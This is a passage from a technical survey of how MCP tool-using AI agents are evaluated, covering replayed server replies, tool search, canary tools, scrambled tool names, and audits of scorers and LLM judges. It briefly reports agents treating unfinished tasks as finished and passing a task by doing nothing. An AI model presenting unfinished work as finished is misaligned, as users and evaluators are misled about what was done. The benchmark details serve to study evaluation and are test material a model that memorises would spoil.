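Chen and colleagues had the same problem with MCP servers. Three weeks into their study, they had to reinstall four servers, and three tools replied differently afterwards even though the server versions were exactly the same. The servers' developers had fixed the version of their own software but allowed a range of versions for a library that checks arguments. Reinstalling brought in a different version of that library, which changed the error messages. Including these three, seven of the 59 tools changed their replies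 over eleven weeks.

This change is small, but it could help or hurt an agent that relies on an error message to correct its call. Evaluators can avoid the problem by saving the complete installed container and reusing it instead of rebuilding it from a list of versions.

### Freezing a whole system

Cloud-OpsBench has 754 faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service. Wang and colleagues caused each fault in a real system and confirmed that it had the intended effect. They then ran 12 diagnostic tools on everything the tools could inspect and stored the replies. Cases average 599 stored replies for the shop and 1,708 for the ticket service.

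Different agents can investigate the same failed payment by starting with the error logs, the list of connected services or the source code. Each query returns the reply that the real system gave when the snapshot was taken, or an error or empty result if the snapshot doesn't cover it.

The stored evidence also lets Wang and colleagues check how an agent reached its diagnosis. In 33% of the shop cases and 29% of the ticket cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence for it. This would be harder to judge on a live system, because the evidence available to each agent could differ.

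Replaying a snapshot works for a cluster because the tools only read, and because the cluster has a limited number of parts to ask about. The same method couldn't cover web search, since nobody could store the reply to every possible query. It also can't test whether an agent would repair the fault, because the agent's actions don't change the snapshot.

### Cached and simulated replies

The idea of storing replies is older than MCP. ToolBench relied on thousands of online services in 2023. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *StableToolBench* that by early 2024 only 44.4% of test calls to those services succeeded. Most of the others failed because a service was unavailable or refused access. When they repeated some of the original ToolBench experiments, every method they tried scored lower than before.

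Their replacement handles each call in up to three steps. It first looks for a stored reply to the same call, and by February 2024 it had about 165,000 of them. If there is none, it calls the real service. If that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a plausible reply based on the service's documentation and up to five real examples. The system stores the new reply, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same one.

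*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) replaced the general-purpose model with one trained to imitate more than 7,000 real services. One version had extra training on about 110,000 stored calls.

Simulation keeps a test running after the services it uses are gone, and it lets agents make calls that nobody has made before. It works well for testing whether an agent picks a sensible tool and fills in the arguments properly. It works much less well for questions of fact, because a simulated share price can look plausible but be wrong. Simulated replies can also contradict each other, and an agent that notices may waste time trying to resolve the contradiction.

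### When replay fails a valid route

Replay avoids invented data by returning only replies that a real server once gave. Its weakness is that one successful run contains very few replies. The share-price recording has 11, compared with hundreds in a Cloud-OpsBench case.

In the share-price task, for example, the checkpoint accepts either `download` or `get_price_history`, and on the live server both would return a year of prices. The explorer used only `download`, so if an agent calls `get_price_history` during replay, the call has no matching record and returns an error. The agent can still pass if it then tries `download`, but it fails if it reports that the prices are unavailable.

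Agents can work in a different order unless one step depends on another, make extra calls, and phrase their arguments a little differently, because the harness accepts a call that is close enough to a recorded one. This tolerance could occasionally help an agent that has made a mistake. If a slightly wrong search term is close enough, the agent gets the results for the right one, which a live service might not have returned.

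A list of interchangeable tools can also be incomplete. Only 15.5% of the tool checkpoints in the collection name more than one tool, and Kamiński and colleagues didn't measure how many valid alternatives are missing. They therefore describe their scores as lower bounds, and human reviewers did find the scorer too strict far more often than too lenient.

They accept these unfair failures because every model then faces the same conditions, whatever the date, so replay is good for comparing models or tracking progress over a year. The comparison is fair only if the failures affect all models about equally, and a model that solves problems in unusual ways could lose more than most. Replay scores are less useful for predicting how often an agent will succeed on the live service, where it can try other approaches but also has to cope with outages and new data.

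Evaluators could reduce the number of valid solutions that replay rejects by recording several successful runs of each task by different agents and combining the recorded replies. They could also run a sample of the tasks both on the live servers and by replay on the same day, and have people check the runs that passed live but failed in replay. This would let them estimate how many valid solutions replay rejects, and whether it rejects more for some models than for others.

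## Controlled experiments on finding the right tool

In the main replay tests by Kamiński and colleagues, the model always saw the tools it needed, mixed with some it didn't. An agent connected to dozens of servers, however, may never see the right tool, because it may be one of thousands. Researchers use "discovery" for both situations and several others, so two papers on tool discovery may have measured different abilities.

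### Five meanings of discovery

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow. Discovery could then mean any of the following:

| Meaning | What happens in the Oslo example |
|---|---|
| Listing | The client asks the weather server for its tools and gets back `weather_current` and `weather_forecast` |
| Choosing | The model sees 15 tools, including `weather_forecast`, and has to pick it |
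| Searching | The model sees only a search tool and has to find `weather_forecast` among thousands |
| Learning by trial | The model sees a tool called `fn_32e7` with no description and has to call it to find out what it does |
| Coping with change | The server replaces `weather_forecast` with a different tool while the agent is working |

Every test on MCP servers relies on listing the available tools. Software does the listing, so a complete list shows that the connection works but is no evidence of the model's ability.

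Most of the main MCP benchmarks test whether a model can choose the right tools from a list that contains them. MCP-Atlas gives the model 6 to 37 tools per task, always including the needed ones, with distractors from similar categories. Bandi and colleagues present it as a test of discovery, and its requests do leave the model to work out which tools it needs. MCP-Universe, MCP-Bench and Toolathlon also show the model the tools it needs. MCPMark adds no distractors, though the model still has to choose among one server's tools. *LiveMCPBench* instead makes the model search for tools.

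### Choosing from a short list

Kamiński and colleagues tested whether distractors that are more confusing make it harder to choose the right tool. They gave five models 350 tasks and varied the share of distractors that had the same name as a needed tool but belonged to another server. Even when every distractor was of this kind, the models' scores stayed within the margin of error, and the models called a tool with the right name on the wrong server in only about 1% of runs.

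In a second test, the team compared six ways of picking distractors. They had predicted that distractors with similar descriptions would cause at least 15 percentage points more wrong-server calls than random ones, but the difference was 0.6 points. GLM-5.1 solved 56% of tasks with the similar distractors and 59% with the random ones, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro solved 58% and 55%, respectively.

Capable models therefore seem to choose well from a short list of real tools. This result may not hold when tool descriptions are misleading, a case the next study examined.

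### Why a model picks the wrong tool

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted "canary" tools, each designed to attract a particular kind of mistake. They made six variants of each of 12 ordinary tools on five MCP servers, and gave eight models 120 tasks. If a model calls a canary, the canary's type suggests why the model chose badly.

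The table shows how often models called each type when it was present. The middle column gives the average for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the last column is for a small open model.

| Canary | Example | Suggested mistake | Six larger models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | `advanced_news_search` for ordinary news | Preferring the tool with the grandest claims | 21.6% | 19.7% |
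| Prerequisite blindness | `private_read_file` for a local file | Missing a hint that the tool needs authorization | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | `get_forecast_mumbai`, which covers one city | Choosing a tool that is too narrow | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | `find_online`, which returns stored data, for the latest exchange rate | Ignoring the description | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Temporal decoy | `news_search_2023` for the latest news | Ignoring the date | 0.9% | 25.5% |
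| Parameter trap | `get_weather_v2`, which needs a key the agent lacks | Not checking the required arguments | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The larger models rarely called four of the six types of canary, but their overall rates differed a lot. On average, canaries made up 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's calls per task, 18% of GPT-5.2's and 31% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 called a capability mirage in 58% of the tasks that had one.

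Models might have avoided canaries just by spotting boastful or suspicious phrases, so Anand and Chattaraj rewrote the descriptions in plainer language and ran the tasks again. The average for the three strongest models hardly changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%. After calling a canary, agents that went on to call a correct tool completed the task 52% of the time, compared with 16% for those that didn't.

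Some of the mistakes are debatable. One run counted as a failure because Claude Opus 4.8 used `get_forecast_mumbai` when the user had asked for the forecast for Mumbai. Choosing a unit converter advertised as more precise isn't clearly wrong either, unless it costs more or gives a worse answer. Capability mirages account for most of the canary calls by larger models, so the study is better evidence that tool descriptions influence these models than that the models reason badly. The study also used few tasks, all written by one person, and its tools returned made-up data.

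### Searching 527 tools

*LiveMCPBench* has 527 tools on 70 servers and 95 everyday tasks, such as checking share prices or putting a news summary in a PDF. Three computer science students proposed 300 tasks and tried to complete them with the tools. Three others checked the results and reduced the set to 95. The students used only 150 of the 527 tools, so most of them serve as distractors.

The agent starts with two tools, `route` for searching and `execute` for running what it finds. A search works like this:

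1. The model writes a query with two parts, one describing the kind of server it wants and one describing the tool.
2. An embedding model converts both parts into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, so a program can compare the query with stored descriptions of the servers and tools.
3. The program combines the similarity of the server, *s*, with the similarity of the tool, *t*:

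$$\text{score} = s \times t \times \max(s, t)$$

4. The agent gets the five tools with the highest scores. It can run one of them or search again with a different query.

The formula favours a tool that matches very well on one of the two measures. A tool with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, scores 0.32, while a tool with 0.65 for both scores 0.27, although their averages are the same.

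Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate of the 12 models tested, at 79%, though the benchmark's scores have proved unstable. The model made about three searches per task. Its success rate fell to 64% when the search returned one tool instead of five. Returning ten tools made no difference.

People then classified the failed runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In half of them, the model wrote a reasonable query but the search returned the wrong tools. For example, a search for a way to convert a YouTube video to MP3 missed a downloader whose description mentioned extracting audio tracks. Another 13% failed because of a poor query, such as one asking for a single tool that could both find the news and create a PDF. In 18%, the model found the right tool but used it incorrectly, and the remaining 18% had other causes, such as timeouts.

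These shares come from the two models that did best on the benchmark, and weaker models may write worse queries. Still, the shares suggest that the score depends heavily on the embedding model, which is the same for every agent and which none of them chose.

### Hiding the tools a task needs

Kamiński and colleagues measured the effect of search more directly. They took 150 of their recorded tasks, with equal numbers of short, medium and long tool chains, and changed only which tools the model saw:

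- In the chosen list, the model saw about eight tools, including all the needed ones.
- In retrieval, it saw the 4, 8, 16 or 32 tools whose names and descriptions were most similar to the request, according to an embedding model.
- In routing, a two-step program first picked servers and then picked tools from them.
- In the whole catalogue, it saw all 1,168 tools at once.

Each model attempted each task once per condition, with these pass rates:

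| Tools shown | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen list | 37.3% | 42.7% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 retrieved | 16.7% | 21.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| 8 retrieved | 21.3% | 24.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% |
| 16 retrieved | 24.0% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 38.0% |
| 32 retrieved | 28.7% | 34.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Routing | 28.0% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Whole catalogue | Not run | Not run | 36.0% | Not run |

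The pass rates were 16 to 23 points lower with eight retrieved tools than with the chosen list. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, but a separate sample of 150 tasks gave a similar drop of 21 points for one of the models.

MiniMax's results suggest that missing tools do more harm than extra ones. Its score fell by 20 points when it had eight retrieved tools, a list about as long as the chosen one but often lacking something the model needed. The score fell by only eight points when the model had the whole catalogue, which included every tool it needed along with more than a thousand it had to ignore. The eight-point drop amounts to 12 tasks for a single model, so its exact size is uncertain.

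With eight retrieved tools instead of the chosen list, the four models kept between 55% and 58% of their original scores, so strong models didn't handle retrieval worse than weak ones did. The paper reports that retrieval lowers the strongest models' scores the most and narrows the gap between models. This is true in points, as the gap between the best and worst model fell from 16.7 to 9.3, but the highest score always loses the most points when every score falls by roughly the same proportion.

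### Working the split

An agent that has to use particular tools succeeds only if it sees them and then uses them well. The pass rate can therefore be split into two parts:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tools shown}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{tools shown})$$

This excludes successes without the needed tools, which occurred once in 1,905 attempts. The figure is low at least partly because the scorer requires a call to one of the tools it lists for each step. On a live service, an agent might solve the task with a different tool.

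Eight retrieved tools covered everything the task needed in 72 of the 150 tasks, or 48%. For this condition, the team ran each task three times and counted it as solved only if all three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Needed tools shown | Solved when shown | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 40.3% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 45.8% | 22.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 48% | 41.7% | 20.0% |
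| Qwen | 48% | 52.8% | 25.3% |

Qwen's overall score is 0.48 × 0.528, or 0.253. That score alone doesn't show why Qwen fails about three-quarters of the time. It lost more than half of the tasks before making its first call, so most of its failures did not come from using tools badly.

The search found every tool a task needed for 37% of tasks when it retrieved four tools, 63% when it retrieved 16 and 75% when it retrieved 32. But a better search wouldn't necessarily raise the overall score in proportion. On a single attempt, Qwen solved about 64% of the tasks whose tools were all among the eight retrieved, and about 53% of those whose tools were all among the 32. The longer list adds distractions, and the tasks it covers are probably harder too, since a task that needs many tools is less likely to have all of them near the top.

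The paper's figures by chain length also support this, falling from 82.7% for short chains to 55.9% for medium ones and 50.2% for long ones. These figures may be the share of needed tools that the search found, which is a more lenient measure than the share of tasks with every needed tool shown. They can't be the stricter measure, because the three groups are the same size and the figures would then average 48%, but they average 63%.

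### How tool search works

Search systems differ in what they use as the query. RAG-MCP, which Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun published in 2025, searches with the user's request and gives the model only the best matches. This needs no extra step from the model, but users often leave part of the work out of their requests. Someone who asks an agent to update a list of job candidates may not mention that it will have to open PDF files.

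In MCP-Zero, from Xiang Fei and colleagues the same year, the model describes the tool it needs when it needs one, much as in *LiveMCPBench*. It can therefore search again after reading a file and finding what is missing. Each search takes another turn, though, and the model has to recognise when it needs a tool.

The systems also rank the results differently. An older method called BM25 counts the words that a query and a description share, giving more weight to rare words. It is fast and good at matching exact names, but it would find no match between "convert to MP3" and "extract audio tracks". Embeddings can connect phrases like these, though not reliably, as the YouTube example shows. A reranker is a model that reads the query and a description together, which is slower, so systems usually apply it only to the top candidates.

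Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, combine all three methods. They work at Arcade, a company that runs tools for business agents, and tested its product. Arcade's catalogue has about 8,200 tools, with definitions totalling 1.76 million tokens. Instead of the full catalogue, the agent gets three tools: one to search, one to run what it finds and one to list the available applications.

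### Finding every tool a task needs

A tool search can score well on average and still leave most long tasks impossible. Partee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find an issue in the project tracker Linear and then edit it. If the search returns only the editing tool, it has found half of the tools the agent needs, but the agent can't complete the task.

They therefore distinguish two measures. Recall@10 is the share of needed tools that appear in the first ten results, and Completeness@10 is the share of queries for which every needed tool appears there. If a search finds each tool 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the tools for a four-tool task only 66% of the time:

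$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

On ToolRet, a public collection of 7,961 queries and 44,453 tools, their system had a Recall@10 of 55.2% and a Completeness@10 of 45.2%, compared with 37.0% and 28.8% for BM25. The better system therefore left at least one needed tool out of its top ten results for more than half of the queries.

The same product did much better in complete sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first search returned every tool the task required in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93%. However, it searched only 100 tools in these sessions, so the figure doesn't show how well it would do with the full catalogue of 8,200.

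The first searches missed 24 required calls, and Partee and colleagues attribute only one of these to bad ranking. In most cases, the agent hadn't asked for the tool. The Claude runs on *LiveMCPBench* had the opposite pattern, with far more failures from bad results than from bad queries. The smaller catalogue and the specially trained ranking models could explain the difference. The model's ability to work out what to ask for probably matters more as search gets better.

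### Tool search in commercial products

Model vendors introduced tool search mainly to save space. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before the agent reads a request. AI in Testing Daily's *MCP Pauses, Router Prompt Leaks, and Dirty Workspace Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Anthropic now says tool search reduces tool definitions by over 85% when several servers are connected.

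OpenAI's tool search gives the model a short list of the available tools and lets it look up full definitions when it needs them. *Introducing GPT‑5.4* describes a March 2026 test on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers connected. Tool search used 47% fewer tokens than putting every definition in the prompt, with the same accuracy.

The vendors' results seem to contradict the large losses in Kamiński's experiment, but they mostly use a different comparison:

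| Test | Search compared with | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiński and colleagues, 8 tools | A chosen list with every needed tool | 16 to 23 points lower |
| Kamiński and colleagues, 32 tools, MiniMax | All 1,168 tools | 0.7 points higher |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | All 36 MCP-Atlas servers | No change |
| Partee and colleagues, Codex | A list of 100 tools | 0.9 points higher |

Searching for tools can't do better than a short list that already contains everything the task needs, but it can help when the alternative is a very long list, because it removes distractions. In Kamiński's experiment, the program also searched only once, using the words of the request, while OpenAI's model can see what is available and look up more tools as it works.

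In Anthropic's internal tests, its tool search raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%, according to Stacklok, which sells a rival product. Stacklok notes that the tasks and data aren't public. Arcade, another competitor, put the search's accuracy at about 60%. All three companies have a commercial interest in the results, so their figures are a poor substitute for an independent test on a shared catalogue.

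Search doesn't always reduce token use either. In the Codex sessions of Partee and colleagues, agents that searched once used about 28% fewer input tokens than agents with the 100-tool list, but those that searched three times used 32% more. For simple lookups with 8 to 37 tools, search increased input tokens by 22%. A fixed list therefore makes sense for an agent that needs only a couple of dozen tools.

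### Whether search belongs to the agent or the harness

Search can be part of the agent under test or part of the harness, depending on what the evaluator wants to compare.

To compare models, an evaluator should make search part of the harness by showing every model the same tools, or at least giving them all the same search system. Kamiński's retrieval conditions work this way. The models had no influence on the search, so the 48% depends on the embedding model and the tasks, and would be the same whichever model was tested.

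An evaluation that compares complete products should treat search as part of the agent. A company choosing between two coding agents will get each one's search system along with its model, so failing to find a tool is a fault of the product. The harness should therefore connect the whole catalogue and let each agent search it. Giving both agents a short list of tools would hide a difference in search that the company's staff will notice every day.

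*LiveMCPBench* falls between the two. The model chooses when to search and what to search for, but the benchmark's search system ranks the results. The scores are useful for comparing how well models search with that system, but less useful for predicting how well they would do with their own vendor's search.

Kamiński and colleagues argue that a pass rate can't be interpreted unless the evaluator also reports which tools the model saw. For tests with search, evaluators could also publish both parts of the split. A team with a score of 25% would then know whether to improve its search or change its model.

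### Learning what a tool does by trying it

Models usually have a tool's name and description to go by, even if the description is poor. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use MCP, simulates a computer system with 28 tools and gives each one a random name, such as `fn_32e7`, and no description. If the agent calls a tool with the wrong arguments, the error message lists the argument names the tool expects, but these are also meaningless, such as `arg_0`.

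The agent has to complete five tasks in a row, such as finding a passcode hidden in the system, with up to 100 actions for each. It can use what it learned about a tool in earlier tasks. Toh and colleagues then made the system less predictable by reassigning a quarter of the tool names between tasks, making 15% of valid calls time out, and requiring the agent to finish certain tasks within ten actions of a trigger.

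The table shows how often models completed all five tasks, with 20 attempts per model in each condition:

| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Random names, some reassigned | 23% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Random names, timeouts | 26% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
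| Random names, action limits | 19% | 70% | 80% | 5% |
| All three changes | 3% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The average score falls sharply when the names become meaningless, but the best models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still worked out what they needed every time. They took far more actions to do it, and Gemini's total for the five tasks rose from 25 to 81. GPT-5.4's low scores partly reflect a lack of persistence, because in every failed run it ended the session itself with actions left.

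The 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 in the last row also makes its performance look worse than it was. It solved 2.85 of the five tasks on average, but a sequence counts as failed if any one of its tasks fails.

MCP agents sometimes meet tools with undocumented quirks, such as the Yahoo Finance server that rejects identical start and end dates. An agent that can learn from an error has an advantage with these tools. ScrambleToolBench is a much more extreme test of that skill than ordinary MCP work, where tools rarely lack a description entirely.

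### When the tools change during a run

Toh and colleagues list MCP-Atlas and MCP-Universe among the benchmarks whose tools stay the same throughout a run. In their own experiments, tool names change without warning, and an old name still works but does something different.

An agent that calls the wrong tool can recover efficiently. Seven of the 28 names move in a circle, so each of those seven tools takes the name of another. Suppose the agent calls the name it remembers for reading files, and the tool pings a network address instead. The agent can then look up the ping tool's old name and call that. If it keeps doing this, it will reach the file reader after at most six extra calls, compared with an average of about 14 if it tried the other names at random.

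Each task needs four tools, so the chance that at least one of them has moved is about 71%, and the expected cost of recovery is

$$\left(1 - \binom{21}{4} \Big/ \binom{28}{4}\right) \times 6 \approx 4.25 \text{ extra actions per task}$$

In the runs they completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 used about 18 and 19 extra actions for each of the four changes. Toh and colleagues conclude that the models search exhaustively when they could reason from what they already know. This criticism is partly unfair, because an agent can't follow the circle past a tool it has never identified, and by the end of the first task the models had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools on average.

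Giving the models a written memory of what each tool does helped in the hardest condition, where Gemini's completion rate rose from 20% to 50%. But memory can also preserve outdated information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called tools by their old names slightly more often with a memory than without one.

Changes to real MCP tools are usually easier to handle. When a developer renames a tool, calls to the old name normally return an error instead of silently running a different function. If the server announces the change and the host passes the new list to the model, the model only has to choose from it.

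## Audits of scoring and repeated runs

The program or LLM judge that scores a run can mistakenly fail an agent that found the right tools and used them well, or pass one that didn't do the job. Evaluators can look for such errors by having people read complete runs and comparing their verdicts with the official ones. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues did this for four tool-use benchmarks.

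Three experts read 496 runs, including the tool calls, the replies, the agent's changes and its final answer, and judged whether the user got what they asked for. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Scoring method | Runs checked | Disagreements | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (retail) | State check, plus checks of what the agent told the customer | 112 | 11 | 9.8% | 6–17% |
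| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, claim by claim | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 8–22% |
| BFCL v4 | Programs that compare calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15–26% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge, whole run | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22–40% |

The intervals, calculated from the number of runs, are wide. LiveMCPBench clearly has a higher error rate than τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas, but the data are not enough to tell which of those two has the higher rate.

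The rates also depend on the agent, and the audit used only Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and only MiniMax M2.7 on the other three benchmarks. The experts spent a total of 10.8 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent under four minutes on it, which isn't much for a long one. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. The audit is therefore better evidence that scoring errors are common than of their exact rate.

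An error rate of 9.8% doesn't mean that a score is wrong by 9.8 points, because wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out. On τ²-bench, the official scorer failed eight runs that the experts passed, and passed three that the experts failed. The agent's score was therefore too low by

$$\frac{8 - 3}{112} \approx 4.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Vaghasiya and colleagues give this split only for τ²-bench, so it is unclear whether the other three scores were too high or too low.

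The paper examsined 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks closely, of which the agent failed 25. In 20 of these failures, the simulated system ended in a different state from the expected one. Sometimes the agent had left out a required action. In other cases the difference was a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of each kind.

### A correct total marked wrong

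The audit's clearest example of a correct run scored as a failure is a τ²-bench task about flights. The user wants to cancel two reservations and asks what their other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It also makes all five expected changes, and the final database matches the expected one.

The run failed because the scorer searched the agent's final message for "1628". According to the audit, $1,628 includes flights that the user had asked to cancel. The state check worked, but the stored answer for the text check was wrong, so an agent that answered correctly could not pass.

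The paper lists this as a retail task, which can't be right, because *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), which trains agents on the same benchmark, describes the retail tools as changing orders and the airline tools as changing reservations. The 112 runs are too many for the airline half, which had 50 tasks in the original τ-bench, so the example may come from a different set of runs. The mistake doesn't affect the example's arithmetic, but it suggests some carelessness in the audit's records.

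Other groups have found many wrong answers in the same family of tests. Princeton HAL, a project that compares agents, lists 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks as having known problems on its *Benchmark* page, and offers a cleaned set with the other 26. The problems include stored answers that give wrong passenger details or require the agent to cancel flights when its policy forbids it.

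Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, corrected tasks in all the older parts of the benchmark when it released τ³-bench in March 2026. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and some from Anthropic. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say which revision they tested, so Sierra may already have fixed some of the errors they found.

Wrong stored answers lower the scores of strong models in particular, because weak models would often have failed those tasks anyway. *SABER* (2025), which tested a method for preventing agents' mistakes on a corrected version of τ-bench, reports that GPT-5 and Claude 4 had more room to improve after the corrections.

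### A pass for doing nothing

In another τ²-bench task, the user asks to return two orders. The agent hands the conversation to a human worker without calling the return tool. The database stays unchanged, which matches the scorer's expected result, so the run passes.

The audit counts this as a wrong pass but doesn't explain why the benchmark's designers expected an unchanged database. If the shop's policy didn't allow the returns, declining to make them would have been correct, and the fault would be that the scorer can't distinguish an agent that checked the policy from one that gave up.

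This weakness could affect quite a few tasks. To study how agents recover from errors, *ReIn* (2026) removed every original τ-bench task that had no stored answer, expected no change to the database or required a transfer to a human. That left 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks. An idle agent would fail some of the removed tasks because they also require it to tell the customer something, but checking only the database state would often miss that failure.

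Evaluators can measure wrong passes by running an agent that does nothing and recording its score. They could also require evidence that the agent looked up the order before refusing. This rule has to accept every reasonable way of looking up the order, or it will fail agents that acted correctly.

### The same test, 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 of 95), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

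They present the 18.9-point gap as a sign of unreliable evaluation. However, chance alone produces large gaps on a test with only 95 tasks. If each task has the same 69.4% chance of success and the tasks don't affect each other, the standard deviation of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.694 \times 0.306}{95}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

If each run's score came from 95 weighted coin flips, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. The highest and lowest of 23 normally distributed scores would then lie about 18 points apart on average, or 3.86 standard deviations, which is close to the observed gap. The observed standard deviation is a little higher than 4.7 points, but with 23 runs its 95% interval is about 4.2 to 7.6 points, so the difference could be chance.

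For independent tasks with a mean score of about 69%, the standard deviation between runs is at most 4.7 points, which occurs when every task has the same chance of being solved. Real scores should vary less, because some tasks are easy enough to solve every time and others are too hard to solve at all. Suppose an agent always solves 48 of the 95 tasks, never solves 11, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 36. Its mean is still about 69%, but the standard deviation is only 3.2 points, and scores from 23 runs would typically span about 12 points.

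So either the outcome of most tasks was quite uncertain, or tasks in the same run tended to succeed and fail together. An hour of slow web searches, for example, could lower the results of many tasks at once. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, so it does not give a maximum in the second case.

Whatever the cause, one run is weak evidence of small differences. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than five points about half the time. In LiveMCPBench's original results, eight of the 12 models scored between 39% and 48%, so one run of each couldn't rank them reliably. Estimating this agent's average score to within three points would take about 13 runs.

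Repeating only the failed tasks inflates an agent's score, so it can't replace repeating every task. Harness Lab, the software that Vaghasiya and colleagues built for the audit, can retry tasks that failed for temporary reasons. If an evaluator used such a feature to retry every failure once, an agent with a 70% chance of solving each task would score about 91%, because it would solve about 70% of the remaining 30% on the second attempt.

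### Whether the agent or the judge varied

Each of the 23 runs was a complete run, so both the agent's work and the judge's verdicts could differ between runs. The default scorer calls a language model twice for each task, first to write a list of criteria from the task's text and then to grade the agent's work against that list. The same work could therefore pass under one list and fail under another. LiveMCPBench includes human-written criteria, but the default scorer uses them only if the first call fails.

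Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate variation in the runs from variation in the judge's scoring. To do so, they would have to save one set of runs and score it many times. Any change in the result would then come from the judge.

Agents' results vary between runs even without a judge. In the replay tests by Kamiński and colleagues, a program did all the scoring, yet even the strongest models solved some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another.

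There is also good evidence that the choice of judge affects scores on LiveMCPBench. Its developers normally use DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, but also scored their saved runs with Qwen2.5-72B, which gave all 12 models lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1 point, while GPT-4.1 mini lost almost 13. No model moved more than two places in the ranking. Qwen2.5-72B rose from eighth to sixth when it judged its own work, but the scores around it were so close that this isn't strong evidence of favouritism.

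The audit used the scorer's default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which is slightly weaker than the recommended judge, DeepSeek-V3. In *LiveMCPBench*, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people on 79% to 81% of runs by Claude models, while GPT-4.1 mini agreed on about 75%. The audit's 30.5% error rate would probably have been lower with DeepSeek-V3, but hardly as low as the rate for τ²-bench.

Most of the judges LiveMCPBench tested agreed with people more often when a model had written the criteria, so machine-written criteria aren't necessarily the problem. The scores become less repeatable because the scorer writes new criteria each time. An evaluator could generate the criteria once, have someone check them, and use the same list for every run.

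Using several judges didn't help much. A majority vote of ten models agreed with people on 78% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 alone. In 45% of DeepSeek-V3's errors on Claude runs, the agent treated an unfinished task as finished or missing information as available, and DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake.

### MCP-Atlas under three judges

Bandi and colleagues had three models judge the answers of all 20 agents on all 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks. These are the pass rates of the six agents that led in May 2026:

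| Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% | 79.1% | 79.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 72.0% | 71.9% |

Gemini, which produces the official scores, gave the highest scores on average, and GPT-5.4 gave the lowest. Muse Spark ranked first under every judge, but Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the judge. The Claude judge ranked it fifth, so the judges don't seem to simply favour models from their own company.

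On MCP-Atlas, changing the judge moved each agent's score by only 2.1 to 4.6 points, compared with almost 13 for GPT-4.1 mini on LiveMCPBench. One likely reason is that every MCP-Atlas judge works from the same fixed list of facts and marks one fact at a time. The judges are also newer and probably better, so it is unclear how much of the smaller shift comes from the method.

Judges can also reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual runs. If one judge passes 82 of 100 runs and another passes 79, they may disagree about as few as three runs, or as many as 39 if they fail entirely different ones. Bandi and colleagues report totals but not how often the judges agreed on the same run.

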